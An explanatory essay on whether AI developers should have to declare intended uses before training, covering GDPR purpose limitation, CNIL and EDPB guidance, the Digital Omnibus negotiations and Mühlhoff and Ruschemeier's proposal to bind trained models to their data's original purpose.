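# Should developers have to declare intended uses before training an AI model?

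## What is purpose limitation, and what could be declared before training?

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law. An organisation that collects personal data (information about an identifiable person) must decide in advance what it wants the data for, and may not later use them in ways incompatible with that purpose. The European Union has had the rule since 1995, and the current version is in the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Some scholars want to extend the rule to artificial intelligence. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that whoever trains an AI model should have to define its purpose, and that nobody should then use the model or pass it on for anything else. The rule was developed for files of personal records, so whether extending it makes sense depends partly on how closely a trained model resembles such a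 file.

### How developers make a model

A developer starts by collecting data. For a large language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, this means trillions of words from web pages, books, computer code and licensed archives. The next stage is pretraining. The model begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set at random. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this until the budget runs out or the gains become too small to matter. The training objective doesn't specify any use. The model learns to translate, program and answer medical questions because these skills help it predict text.

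Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, more carefully selected dataset, such as sample answers that people have written or rated, or one company's documents. By this stage, the developer usually has a specific use in mind. Fine-tuning costs so much less than pretraining that others besides the original developer can often afford it.

A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, which lets it log what they do and cut them off. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. The weights are a file, and seven billion of them at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone with a copy can run the model, fine-tune it for a new job and pass it on, and the original developer may never find out.

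Many models are much simpler than this. A bank or a shop may train one on its own records to predict a single outcome, such as whether a customer will default. The developer has to choose that outcome before training, so it can state a purpose fairly easily. Declaring a purpose is difficult mainly for large, general models.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the weights "model data", a category of their own. Lawyers do not commonly treat weights as personal data, and where they are not personal the GDPR does not follow them when they change hands. (European regulators have since taken the view that this needs checking case by case.)

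### The rule in the GDPR

Article 5(1)(b) requires that personal data be "collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars further processing incompatible with those purposes. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), from the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, then the advisory body of European data protection authorities, divides this principle into two building blocks, purpose specification and compatible use.

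Specifying a purpose means defining it precisely enough to set the limits of the processing. The purpose must also be explicit, so it can't be hidden or ambiguous, and legitimate, so it can't break other laws, such as discrimination law. Data protection law also lets an organisation collect only the data it needs for the purpose and keep them only as long as the purpose requires, so neither limit can be applied without a stated purpose.

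Compatible use is looser than it sounds. A new purpose is not automatically an incompatible one, and Funta and Kohlenz (2026) describe the rule as a framework for changing purposes, not a rigid ban. Under Article 6(4) of the *General Data Protection Regulation*, the person's consent can license a new purpose, and so can a law that meets certain conditions. Otherwise the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, has to weigh at least five things:

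- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller;
- the nature of the data, in particular whether they fall into specially protected categories, such as health, or concern criminal offences;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

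The article attaches no weights to the five, and the list is open.

The Working Party illustrates the test with a department store that analysed purchases made with its loyalty card, using software to predict which customers were pregnant, and by how many months. The terms on the store's website mentioned only that "loyalty card data may be used for marketing purposes", including special offers and coupons. A father learned that his teenage daughter was pregnant after advertisements for baby products arrived at the house. The purposes were closely linked, since both were marketing, and shopping lists look innocuous. But no customer would have expected the prediction, the consequences were serious, and the store had neither explained its method nor obtained real consent. The Working Party saw a strong indication of incompatibility. It took a more favourable view of a garden retailer that let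 customers choose whether to have their purchases analysed, explained how, and then offered one of them a cheap lawnmower at about the time her old one was failing. The two companies had nearly the same stated purpose, and the assessments differed mostly because of what the customers could foresee.

### Research, archives and statistics

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the *General Data Protection Regulation*, reusing data for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if the controller meets the conditions of Article 89. That article requires safeguards, above all keeping the data to the minimum, and researchers who can reach their goal with data that no longer identify anyone must use such data. National or EU law may also limit people's rights, such as the right to see or correct their data, where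 those rights would seriously impair the research. If the same processing also serves another purpose, these exemptions cover only the research part.

The extent of this privilege has long been open to argument. The Working Party read the equivalent clause in the older law as an application of the ordinary compatibility test, in which safeguards weigh heavily, rather than an exception to it. Recital 50 of the GDPR, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, leans toward a more generous reading, stating that such reuse "should be considered to be compatible lawful processing operations".

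The European Commission wants to settle the matter in favour of researchers through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law from November 2025. It would treat reuse for research, archives and statistics as compatible with the original purpose "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)", according to the side-by-side text in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026). It would also add a definition of scientific research under which the work "may also aim to further a commercial interest". EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to combining the two changes because companies could then claim the research privilege for commercial AI development. I think EDRi is right to worry about this, because the compatibility change alone does little more than move Recital 50 into the binding text, while a wide definition of research determines who can use it.

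The European Parliament is split on that definition. According to Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), some members have tabled amendments confirming that developing and training AI systems can be scientific research, while others, from the far left and the far right, would exclude it. Of the two members steering the file, Aura Salla follows the OECD's broad template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand would confine research to autonomous work in the public interest. The Council, where the member states sit, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). An earlier Council working paper paired a stricter definition, whose criteria included independence and verifiable results, with automatic compatibility for anything that met it. Negotiations between the institutions have to wait for Parliament's position, according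 to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* still called them upcoming on 27 November. The 2016 wording of Article 5(1)(b) remains the law until the negotiations finish.

### Where the rule came from

In July 1973, an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, which proposed a code of five principles for computerised records. One principle was that people must have a way to prevent information about them obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. In the US, later versions of the code are called the Fair Information Practice Principles.

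Europe acted at almost the same time. As the Working Party recounts, a Council of Europe resolution of September 1973 on private data banks barred use for other purposes without "appropriate authorisation". A 1974 resolution on public data banks was more relaxed, allowing such use if a law, a competent authority or an amendment to the data bank's own rules permitted it. Under the OECD's 1980 guidelines, an organisation must specify its purposes no later than when it collects the data. The Council of Europe's Convention 108, opened for signature in 1981, contributed the word "incompatible", the EU's 1995 directive added "explicit", and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights put processing "for specified purposes" among the basic rights. The American code of 1973 lets the individual veto a new use, whereas under the European compatibility test the controller first assesses whether the use is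 compatible, and an authority or court may review that assessment later.

All these texts address the danger of function creep (the Working Party calls it "mission creep"), the gradual spread of a system or a set of data into uses beyond the original one. The standard example is the US Social Security number, which the government introduced in 1936 to track workers' earnings and which banks, universities and hospitals came to use as a general identifier. Uses can spread this way without any single step looking alarming, so a rule that makes somebody justify each new purpose has some appeal.

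Critics think purpose limitation is outdated. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) collects their arguments. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova argued that big data is valuable only if organisations can reuse data repeatedly, and Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins concluded that purpose limitation would have to be abandoned. Reuse can be beneficial. For example, recordings from voice-operated devices can help train software that predicts a speaker's health. Biega and Finck answer that many systems could work with far less data than they now use, because extra data bring diminishing returns, and that the real obstacles are vague guidance, weak enforcement and the cost of removing personal data from a trained model. Their evidence bears more directly on how much data a system needs than on whether it needs a fixed purpose, and they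 studied profiling and personalisation, not general-purpose models. It weakens the claim that purpose limitation and data minimisation are unworkable everywhere, but it doesn't show a developer how to state the purpose of a chatbot.

### What a developer could declare

"Declaring intended uses" can mean several things. The store's pregnancy model is simple enough to show them apart. Suppose the store had to make a statement before training it:

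| Subject of the declaration | What the store might write |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the data | We collected purchase records for marketing, including offers and coupons. |
| Purpose of the model | We will use the model to choose which coupons to post to which customer. |
| Capabilities | The model will estimate whether a customer is pregnant, and by how many months. |
| Excluded uses | We will not use the model for hiring or insurance, or pass it to anyone who would. |

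Only the line on capabilities mentions pregnancy, so the top two lines could be honest and still not tell customers about it. The capabilities line is a forecast, which can turn out wrong without anyone having lied, while the other three lines record decisions that the store can make and keep. Even if the store had trained its software only to predict the next purchase, the software might have come to track pregnancy, because pregnancy changes what people buy, and the store might have noticed only afterwards. The line on excluded uses restrains a buyer of the model only if some contract or law binds the buyer too.

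Declarations also vary in how binding they are. The OECD's explanatory notes of 1980 listed several ways to specify a purpose, including public declarations, notices to the people concerned, and licences from a supervisory authority.

Under a disclosure rule, the store only has to publish its statement. Customers can give up the card and journalists can ask questions, but the store may change its plans the next year, unless other laws against misleading people prevent it. Under a binding limit, an authority could punish the store for going beyond its statement, for example by selling the coupon model to an insurer. But the store still writes its own limit and has every reason to make it broad, so the limit does little unless somebody polices vague statements. Prior permission requires the store to apply to an authority, which can refuse, and to wait for the answer before training. This gives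 the public a say before the model exists, but it delays training and requires officials to judge something that nobody has built or tested.

What a declaration covers and what legal force it has can vary independently. A law could require permission for the model's purpose but only disclosure of its capabilities. A binding limit on capabilities would be peculiar, since a developer cannot promise that a forecast will come true. It could, however, promise to test for an ability and withhold the model if the ability appears. The GDPR imposes a binding limit on the purpose of the data, generally without requiring prior permission. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would extend the binding limit to the purpose of the model.

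### People who were never in the data

One difficulty with that extension is that data protection law protects the people whom the data describe. The store made its statement about marketing to its own cardholders, and they are the ones who can complain if the store departs from it.

Suppose the store sells a copy of the model to an insurer, which runs it on the purchase records of a woman who has never shopped at the store. If the weights reveal nothing about any individual cardholder, the sale may not harm the cardholders. But the woman may pay more for her insurance, and the store never promised her anything. She does have rights against the insurer, because it is processing her data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier grant this, but point out that people who apply for insurance often have to consent to such processing or go without cover.

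Their case for a purpose rule on models therefore rests on the power a trained model gives its holder over anyone the holder can apply it to, rather than on a promise to the people who supplied the data. They argue that the public should control that power. Such a rule would need someone other than the data subjects to enforce it, and they suggest that developers register models open to high-risk reuse with a supervisory authority.

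## Does European data protection law already require a stated purpose before training?

The GDPR requires developers to have a stated purpose before training if their data include information about identifiable people. Collecting such data, cleaning them and training a model on them all count as processing, so the developer needs a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose before starting. This requirement does not apply to a model trained only on weather records or protein structures. It almost always applies to large language models, because they are trained on web pages that contain many names, and the GDPR covers the personal data in a mixed dataset.

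Buying the data from somebody else doesn't remove the duty. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the national data protection authorities, has published its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for consultation. Under the draft, a developer that hires a firm to scrape web pages (copy them automatically) to its instructions will generally be the controller. If the developer buys a finished dataset instead, buyer and seller are each responsible for their own processing, and the seller is not in principle responsible for what the buyer does next.

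European data protection law requires a stated purpose only for personal data. The duty covers collecting that data and training on it. It applies to the finished model only if the model still contains personal data, which is harder to determine than it looks.

### The French wording

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, has explained what the statement of purpose should contain. Its guidance first distinguishes developers who already know the system's operational use from those who don't.

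If the developer knows how the model will be used, that use determines the purpose of training. The CNIL's example is an organisation that collects photographs of trains in service, passengers included, to train an algorithm that measures how crowded they are. The purpose of training is specified, explicit and legitimate if the purpose of measuring crowding is. A developer may name several uses, provided each one meets the standard. Training and operation are still separate processing operations, and the developer has to settle the legal basis, the notice to passengers and the storage period for each.

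Often the developer doesn't know. The CNIL imagines an organisation that trains an image classifier and publishes it for anyone to adapt. One user might count people on station platforms with it, and another might look for defects in factory goods. Here the developer must name two things together: the type of system, and its technically feasible functions and capabilities. The second part means a list of what the developer can "reasonably foresee at the development stage". The CNIL gives examples of statements that pass and fail (the longer ones are condensed here):

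| Statement of purpose | CNIL's view |
|---|---|
| Development of a large language model that can answer questions, write text to suit a context (emails, letters, reports, computer code), translate, summarise, correct and classify text, analyse feelings, "etc." | Accepted |
| Development of a voice recognition model that can identify a speaker and the speaker's language, age, gender, "etc." | Accepted |
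| Development of a computer vision model that can detect vehicles, pedestrians, street furniture, road signs, traffic lights, "etc." | Accepted |
| "Development of a generative AI model" | Rejected: no capabilities |
| "Development and improvement of an AI system" | Rejected: neither type nor capabilities |
| "Development of a model to identify a person's age" | Rejected: no type |

The last rejection is odd because someone whose photograph or voice is in the dataset learns more from "identify a person's age" than from the accepted sentence about language models, which would fit nearly any chatbot. The developer could also fix the rejected statement just by adding the words "voice recognition". All three accepted statements end in "etc.", so even an accepted list is open-ended.

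The CNIL recommends, but does not require, further details. A developer could name the foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk, such as those that would make a system "high risk" under the EU AI Act. It could name functions that the design excludes, such as a language model that handles only short texts, a vision system too slow for real-time detection, or a classifier whose fixed categories exclude emotions. It could also describe the conditions of use, including whether it will publish the model or sell access to it, and give examples of what customers might do. These optional details are the most informative part of the statement for anyone worried about secondary uses. The CNIL notes that a developer may be able to specify the design limits only after testing and validation, in which case that part of the declaration would come after training.

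The CNIL also advises the developer to remind whoever deploys the system to define their own purpose as precisely as possible. While still building the system, the developer should consider the risks of known or reasonably possible deployments, even if another organisation will be responsible for those deployments.

Developers have objected that nobody can set a purpose for a model that may develop unexpected characteristics. The CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), a summary of the regulator's recommendations from January, answers that the requirement to state a purpose has to adapt to AI without disappearing.

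### The European and British wording

The CNIL's guidance addresses organisations under French supervision. The main EU-wide text is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish authority requested because the national authorities had no common position on AI models. National authorities should take "utmost account" of it.

In paragraph 64, the EDPB first asks which processing activity is at stake, since development and deployment may form one activity or several, under different controllers. It accepts that a developer cannot always determine the purpose of deployment early on, but says some context for the deployment should already be clear. The developer should explain how that context informs the purpose of development. Authorities should expect "a certain degree of detail", which may include the type of model, its expected functionalities, whether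 the developer means to keep the model in-house or sell it, and whether the aim is mainly research or commercial.

The EDPB's elements are similar to the CNIL's, but the CNIL requires developers to state the model's type and capabilities, whereas the EDPB lists these as examples of what a developer might tell an authority. The EDPB also asks how the model will be brought to market, which the CNIL treats as optional. Neither requires the developer of a general model to name the products or customers it has in mind.

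The opinion also does not analyse the compatibility of purposes, and the EDPB says that authorities should assess whether Article 6(4) applies. The only EU-wide text on purpose in model training therefore covers how to specify a purpose but not when a developer may change it.

The EDPB's 2026 draft on web scraping adds little. Paragraph 23 restates the principle in one sentence and refers back to the 2024 opinion. Paragraph 50 is more concrete, recommending that developers of a general-purpose model whose precise use is still undecided refer to the objective of the development, in particular whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. But this advice is part of the test for legitimate interest, the legal basis on which most private developers rely, and the EDPB explains two paragraphs earlier that an interest is broader than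 a purpose, so a developer that wrote "commercial, external" would have described its interest but said almost nothing about its purpose.

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. In its 2024 consultation on generative AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, treated developing a general model and building an application on it as different purposes, each needing its own explanation. It warned that developers who rely on very broad purposes would struggle to explain what processing those purposes cover, and it kept this position in its conclusions that December. The distinction is useful because it stops a company from treating later products as part of the original training, but it still leaves the general model's purpose to be described in general terms.

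### Could the developer of a language model fail?

Any company that trains a large language model could truthfully copy the sentence the CNIL accepts, whether it plans to build a homework helper or sell software to the police. The sentence therefore does not limit what the developer builds.

A stated purpose can fail because it is too vague, and the CNIL would reject "improving our services" or "developing AI". Even a precise purpose fails if it is unlawful. The EDPB's draft requires the purpose of scraping to be lawful, and refers to a joint statement by data protection authorities on intimate images of real people made without their consent.

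A third way is to leave out something the developer knew. Suppose a company's previous model could guess a writer's age or home town from a few posts. The company can reasonably foresee that the next model will too, so under the CNIL's rule it ought to say so, and writing "etc." is a poor excuse for leaving it out. This is probably the most valuable effect of the wording, because a regulator can ask the developer what its last model did and why that isn't on the list. To comply, though, the developer only has to name the ability, not train it away or forbid customers to use it.

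A stated purpose is also supposed to limit what data an organisation collects, through the principle of data minimisation. If an organisation only wants to count passengers, a regulator can tell it that it doesn't need their names. But almost any text is useful for training a language model. The EDPB says that minimisation does not prohibit training on large volumes of data. It asks developers to define collection criteria, filter out data such as bank transactions and locations where they aren't needed, and avoid sites used mainly by minors. These precautions are sensible, but they would be the same for nearly every language model, so they don't depend on the stated purpose.

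The rule limits reuse of the dataset. If a developer gathers web pages to train a language model and later wants to build a search engine for looking people up from them, its purpose has changed. It must then pass the compatibility test, get consent, or rely on a law that permits the new use.

When a developer does not yet know how a model will be used, the CNIL lets it state the model's expected capabilities instead. The developer must still declare something before training, but the declaration predicts what the model can do and does not commit the developer to a use. A developer that said its model could classify text would not contradict that statement by selling the model to an insurer, so the CNIL loses most of its power to hold developers to what they declare.

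### The older dispute, and the courts

Tal Zarsky, a law professor in Israel, predicted this kind of trouble in *Incompatible* (2017). He argued that the GDPR's principles clash with big data analysis, which looks for patterns nobody has thought of beforehand, so an organisation would have to tell people about forms of processing it couldn't yet know. Biega and Finck instead blame vague guidance and weak enforcement. Funta and Kohlenz see less of a clash because they read the rule as flexible.

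The CNIL's guidance partly supports both sides. Zarsky was right that a developer of general models cannot state a purpose in the ordinary sense, and the regulator had to loosen the requirement to keep it. But the guidance is no longer vague about how to word a purpose, and it is easy to apply to systems with a known use. Compatible use, the half of the rule that Funta and Kohlenz stress and the EDPB left aside, remains unsettled.

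The leading judgment on reusing personal data for a new purpose, case C-77/21, did not involve AI. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied customer data into a test database after a technical fault and failed to delete it afterwards. An ethical hacker later gained access to it. In October 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that purpose limitation does not rule out storing customers' data in a second database to run tests and correct errors, if this is compatible with the original purpose. The two purposes must have a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link, and the new use must not depart from what customers could legitimately expect. Testing met these conditions fairly easily, because errors in the database could harm the service that customers had paid for. Keeping the copy longer than the tests required breached a separate principle, storage limitation.

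A phone company that trained a support chatbot on its own support calls could make a decent argument from *Digi*. The argument would be much weaker if the company used the calls to train a general model for sale to outsiders, since that would not help the customers who made the calls. The Court of Justice has not yet drawn this distinction for model training.

In the best-known national ruling, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne in May 2025 refused a German consumer association's request for an urgent order against Meta, which planned to train its AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court accepted that training AI systems was a legitimate purpose and that Meta had no equally effective, less intrusive way to achieve it. It also gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object or change their settings. This was a preliminary assessment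 in summary proceedings, and most of the argument concerned the legal basis. Still, "training AI systems" was specific enough for the court to balance the competing interests, though the CNIL rejects that sort of phrase.

Regulators have also focused on other parts of the law. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Irish Data Protection Commission's review of its five years of supervising AI, has chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on purpose limitation.

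### When a model leaves the GDPR

Purpose limitation applies only to personal data, so it no longer applies to a finished model if the developer can show that the model contains none. The EDPB's 2024 opinion sets out the test for showing this.

The EDPB points out that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even though they don't store records the way a customer file does, and that researchers have extracted personal data from some models. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is insignificantly likely that anyone could extract their personal data directly from the model, and insignificantly likely that a query would produce such data, intentionally or not. The authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the risk of unintended reuse or disclosure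 of the model.

The EDPB expects most models to need a thorough evaluation and lists what an authority could look at:

- the choice of sources, and any filtering of personal data before training;
- training methods that reduce memorisation, such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single person's data can change the result much;
- measures that stop the model from putting out personal data;
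- attacks the developer has run against its own model, bearing in mind that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks;
- documentation of all this.

When anyone can download a model, the number of people with access and the methods they might use are unknown, so an authority may demand tougher tests than for a model that only employees can access. If the developer can't document effective measures, the authority may find a breach of the duty of accountability on that ground alone. Some models can never pass these tests, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

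The GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model, as long as that operation involves no personal data. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before somebody deploys it, the EDPB considers that the earlier unlawfulness should not affect the later operation. An authority can still act against the training itself, but a purpose that the developer stated for the data does not restrict the anonymous model, and the developer may sell it for any use that other laws allow.

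If the model fails the test, passing it on counts as processing personal data, and the purpose rule continues to apply. A company that deploys such a model should first check, in proportion to the risk, that the developer did not build it on unlawfully processed data. The result is a little perverse. The more a model retains about the people in its training data, the longer purpose limitation restrains its owner, while a developer that takes privacy seriously is freer to repurpose its model. That is defensible if the rule is meant to protect those people. But it does nothing for someone outside the training data whom an insurer scores with the model, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to fill this gap.

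### Latitude for research

The other exception, for scientific research, is only partial. The developer must still state a purpose, but the CNIL accepts one that is less precise or leaves some of the research aims open, and lets the developer clarify it as the project progresses.

The CNIL is willing to presume that a project is research when a university or public research centre builds the dataset, or when a public research funder pays for it. Private projects without public funding must in principle meet five criteria from the OECD's manual for measuring research and development. The work has to aim at new results, rest on original and non-obvious ideas, be uncertain in its outcome, follow a planned scientific method, and lead to results that others can reproduce or transfer. A company's language model project might well meet the first four, but the fifth is harder to meet if the company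 publishes neither its method nor its data. The CNIL's example is a modest proof of concept, which shows that machine learning can be robust with less training data and which the developers document for publication.

The UK has gone further by statute. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research to include privately funded and commercial work, and treats reuse for research as compatible with the original purpose if the required safeguards are in place. The European Commission now proposes something similar for the EU. A commercial laboratory in Britain therefore has a better chance of having its experiments count as research, although a product built on them may not.

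### What the Digital Omnibus would change

Besides its changes for research, the Digital Omnibus contains a provision about AI. The Commission proposed it as a new Article 88c of the GDPR, and the Council's October position (ST 14756/2026) has its own version, Article 88bis.

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, Article 88bis would mainly allow organisations to process personal data to develop and operate AI systems or models on the basis of a legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, but lawyers have disputed whether they may, and the article would settle this in their favour. Companies would still have to balance their interests against people's rights, because that legal basis requires it. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Sensitive data such as health records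 could be present in training data only as an incidental residue. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The Council argues for the changes partly on grounds of cost and partly on grounds of certainty. White reports that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council presidency, said they would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* reports that Ana Gallego Torres, speaking for the Commission, told members of the European Parliament that developers would still have to meet the requirements for legitimate interest.

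The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argues in *AI* (2026) that processing "in the context of AI" would become lawful more or less automatically. It expects companies to use everything they have collected over decades, including chats, for any project with an AI component. It also says that the safeguards the Council added, on the right to object and on technical measures, already apply under existing law.

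noyb is mostly right on that last point. The right to object already covers processing based on legitimate interest, so the Council adds something only where a developer relies on another legal basis. The claim that processing would be automatically lawful is harder to reconcile with Cornelißen's account, in which the balancing test survives. The article would mainly make it pointless to argue that developing AI is not a legitimate interest. Disputes would then be about whether the processing is necessary and whose interests weigh more, and a company would already have the legislator's endorsement of its aim.

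As these accounts describe it, Article 88bis concerns the legal basis for processing data, which is a separate requirement from purpose limitation. An organisation with a legal basis must still specify its purpose and compare any new purpose with the old one. So a developer relying on Article 88bis would still need a statement of purpose like the CNIL's sentence, and a platform that wanted to train on old messages would still have to consider how far training is from its original reason for storing them. A company might argue that Article 88bis is itself a law that can license a new purpose under Article 6(4). But such a law has to be a necessary and proportionate measure to safeguard particular public objectives, and a general permission for AI fits that description badly.

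Naming AI development as a legitimate interest in the GDPR may have a larger effect in practice than in law. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), from the teachers' unions in ETUCE, argues that under a leaked September draft, data that schools collected for teaching could end up in commercial training. Schools would have a strong case against this under the compatibility test, but somebody would have to bring it. Once the GDPR names AI development as a legitimate interest, companies will also be tempted to treat "AI development" as a sufficient purpose. The EDPB's advice on undecided uses already makes legitimate interest and purpose easy to confuse, because it sits under legitimate interest.

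Two other changes bear more directly on purpose limitation. One would treat reuse for research as compatible with the original purpose, and the other would add an Article 25a on pseudonymised data. Under the Council's text, as Cornelißen explains it, such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people in them. A developer that bought a pseudonymised dataset and could not identify anyone in it would therefore not have to state a purpose for using it. The requirement would still apply to the seller and to any later recipient who could identify the people.

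Member states were divided over the Council position. Before the vote, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that a special rule for AI breaks with the GDPR's neutrality between technologies, and Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify the use of real data (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but the noyb statement counts Germany among the supporters. Even if Germany did vote against it, it was hardly defending purpose limitation, since it had been pressing to exempt some businesses, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether.

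Parliament has not yet taken a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in late June 2026 that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Other members then proposed more than 1,500 amendments. Of the two members steering the file, Kaljurand has said she will accept no compromises on data protection, while Salla wants real deregulation and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Ströbele Romero expects Parliament's position in February 2027.

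## What would purpose limitation for AI models require?

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule no longer applies once a model is anonymous. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier designed their proposal to apply from that point. They published it in *AI Law and Regulation* in 2024 and developed it further in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology* in 2025. They worry that one group will build a model for a good purpose and another will later use it for a bad one.

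### A model that detects depression

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine a research group at a public university hospital that wants to predict psychiatric diagnoses from recordings of patients' voices, as researchers and companies are already trying to do. Patients volunteer recordings and medical records to improve diagnosis and treatment, and the hospital anonymises the data. The resulting model can estimate from a recording whether the speaker is prone to depression or an anxiety disorder. In the example, the group has also trained the model so that its weights contain nothing about any patient.

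Then an insurance company takes an interest. It might obtain the model and run it on the voices of people who ring its hotline. Or it might obtain the anonymised recordings and records and train a model of its own, perhaps mixing in other data. The GDPR applies to some of these steps and not to others:

| Step | Does the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|
| The hospital records patients and gathers their medical records. | Yes. It needs a legal basis and a stated purpose. |
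| The hospital anonymises the material. | Arguably yes, but no purpose is attached to the result. |
| The hospital trains its model on the anonymous material. | No |
| The hospital sells the model to the insurer. | No |
| The hospital gives the insurer the anonymous dataset. | No |
| The insurer trains its own model on the dataset, or builds the hospital's model into a larger scoring program. | No, unless it adds personal data. |
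| The insurer runs either model on a caller's voice. | Yes. The caller has rights against the insurer. |

The law protects the patients whose data trains the model and, when the model is used, the caller, who is a different person. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, a German update of their first article, find a gap between these two stages, when the model can be copied and passed to others.

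On paper, the law protects the caller fairly well. A predicted illness is health data, and consent to processing it counts only if the person agrees freely, so an insurer that turns away everyone who refuses may not have valid consent. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier don't want to rely on this protection, because breaches are hard to prove, the damage in a single case is often small, and few cases reach a court.

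The insurer can also hide what it is doing, as a recruiter does in an example from the German article. The recruiter takes a model that estimates someone's risk of hepatitis B from their social media use and builds it into a program that only answers whether to invite an applicant for interview. The program never displays or stores the estimate, so a rejected applicant can hardly show that it played a part. This also makes discrimination law hard to enforce, since it expects an identifiable victim to sue. The EU AI Act classes software for selecting job applicants as high-risk, but the two authors object that this covers only the final use, not the transfer of a model from one purpose to another.

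In the hospital example, the version in which the insurer gets the dataset may often fail. People can recognise a voice, so it is hard to anonymise recordings and still keep them useful for this kind of research. If the recordings remain personal data, the GDPR limits what the hospital may do with them. The sale of the model is the more realistic danger. Under the Council's proposed Article 25a, however, pseudonymising the recordings could be enough, as long as the insurer could not identify the speakers. There is also a precedent for sharing data in this way. The paper cites UK Biobank, a research database built from volunteers' data, which shared anonymised data with insurance companies.

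### The two rules

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose one rule for models and one for training datasets. The first would let people train, use and transfer a machine learning model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. The second would let an actor train a model on a dataset only if the actor can prove the purposes for which the dataset was originally collected, and only if the model's training and use follow those purposes.

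The model rule would prevent the insurer from using the hospital's model to score applicants, either directly or as part of something larger. The dataset rule would put the burden of proof on the insurer. Anonymous data come with no stated purpose, so the insurer would have to find out why the hospital collected them, and could not train on them otherwise. The paper calls this "backward accountability".

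The developer would also have to name the model's purpose in advance. That purpose would have to fit the one for which the data were gathered and, in the German article, also be legitimate in its own right. This is much stricter than the CNIL's rule, which lets the developer of a general model simply list its expected capabilities.

The dataset rule is much stricter if the purpose of training must "follow" the purpose for which the data were collected. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier have since reworded the rule on their project page so that the two purposes need only be "compatible". Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, observe that companies rarely collect transaction histories or loyalty-card records to train models, and usually want to reuse what they already hold. If training had to follow the original purpose, a supermarket could not use till records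 to forecast how much milk to order, and much ordinary commercial machine learning would become unlawful.

A compatibility test would let the supermarket go ahead, but someone would have to write a better one than the GDPR's. The paper calls the five factors in Article 6(4) much too vague and objects to companies applying them to themselves. It leaves open whether a new use must match the old purpose or only be compatible with it, so it is hard to say how much the proposal would forbid.

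### What a developer would have to do

The duties would build up in stages and apply to anyone who trains or reuses a model. Everyone would have to find out why the training data was collected and check that the model's purpose fits that reason. A hospital that collected the data itself could do this in an afternoon.

Every developer would also have to assess, before training, what else the model could be used for, including unintended uses. The hospital would have to list insurance, recruitment and perhaps police interviews as possible uses. This assumes that developers can foresee such uses, which is easier for a voice classifier than for a language model.

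If the assessment turns up high-risk uses, the developer must register the model with a central authority, which lists it in a public database. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier expect this for models that:

- could serve a use on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, such as recruitment;
- could cause systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms;
- could affect a large number of people, for example because companies build them into office software;
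- are powerful and open-source.

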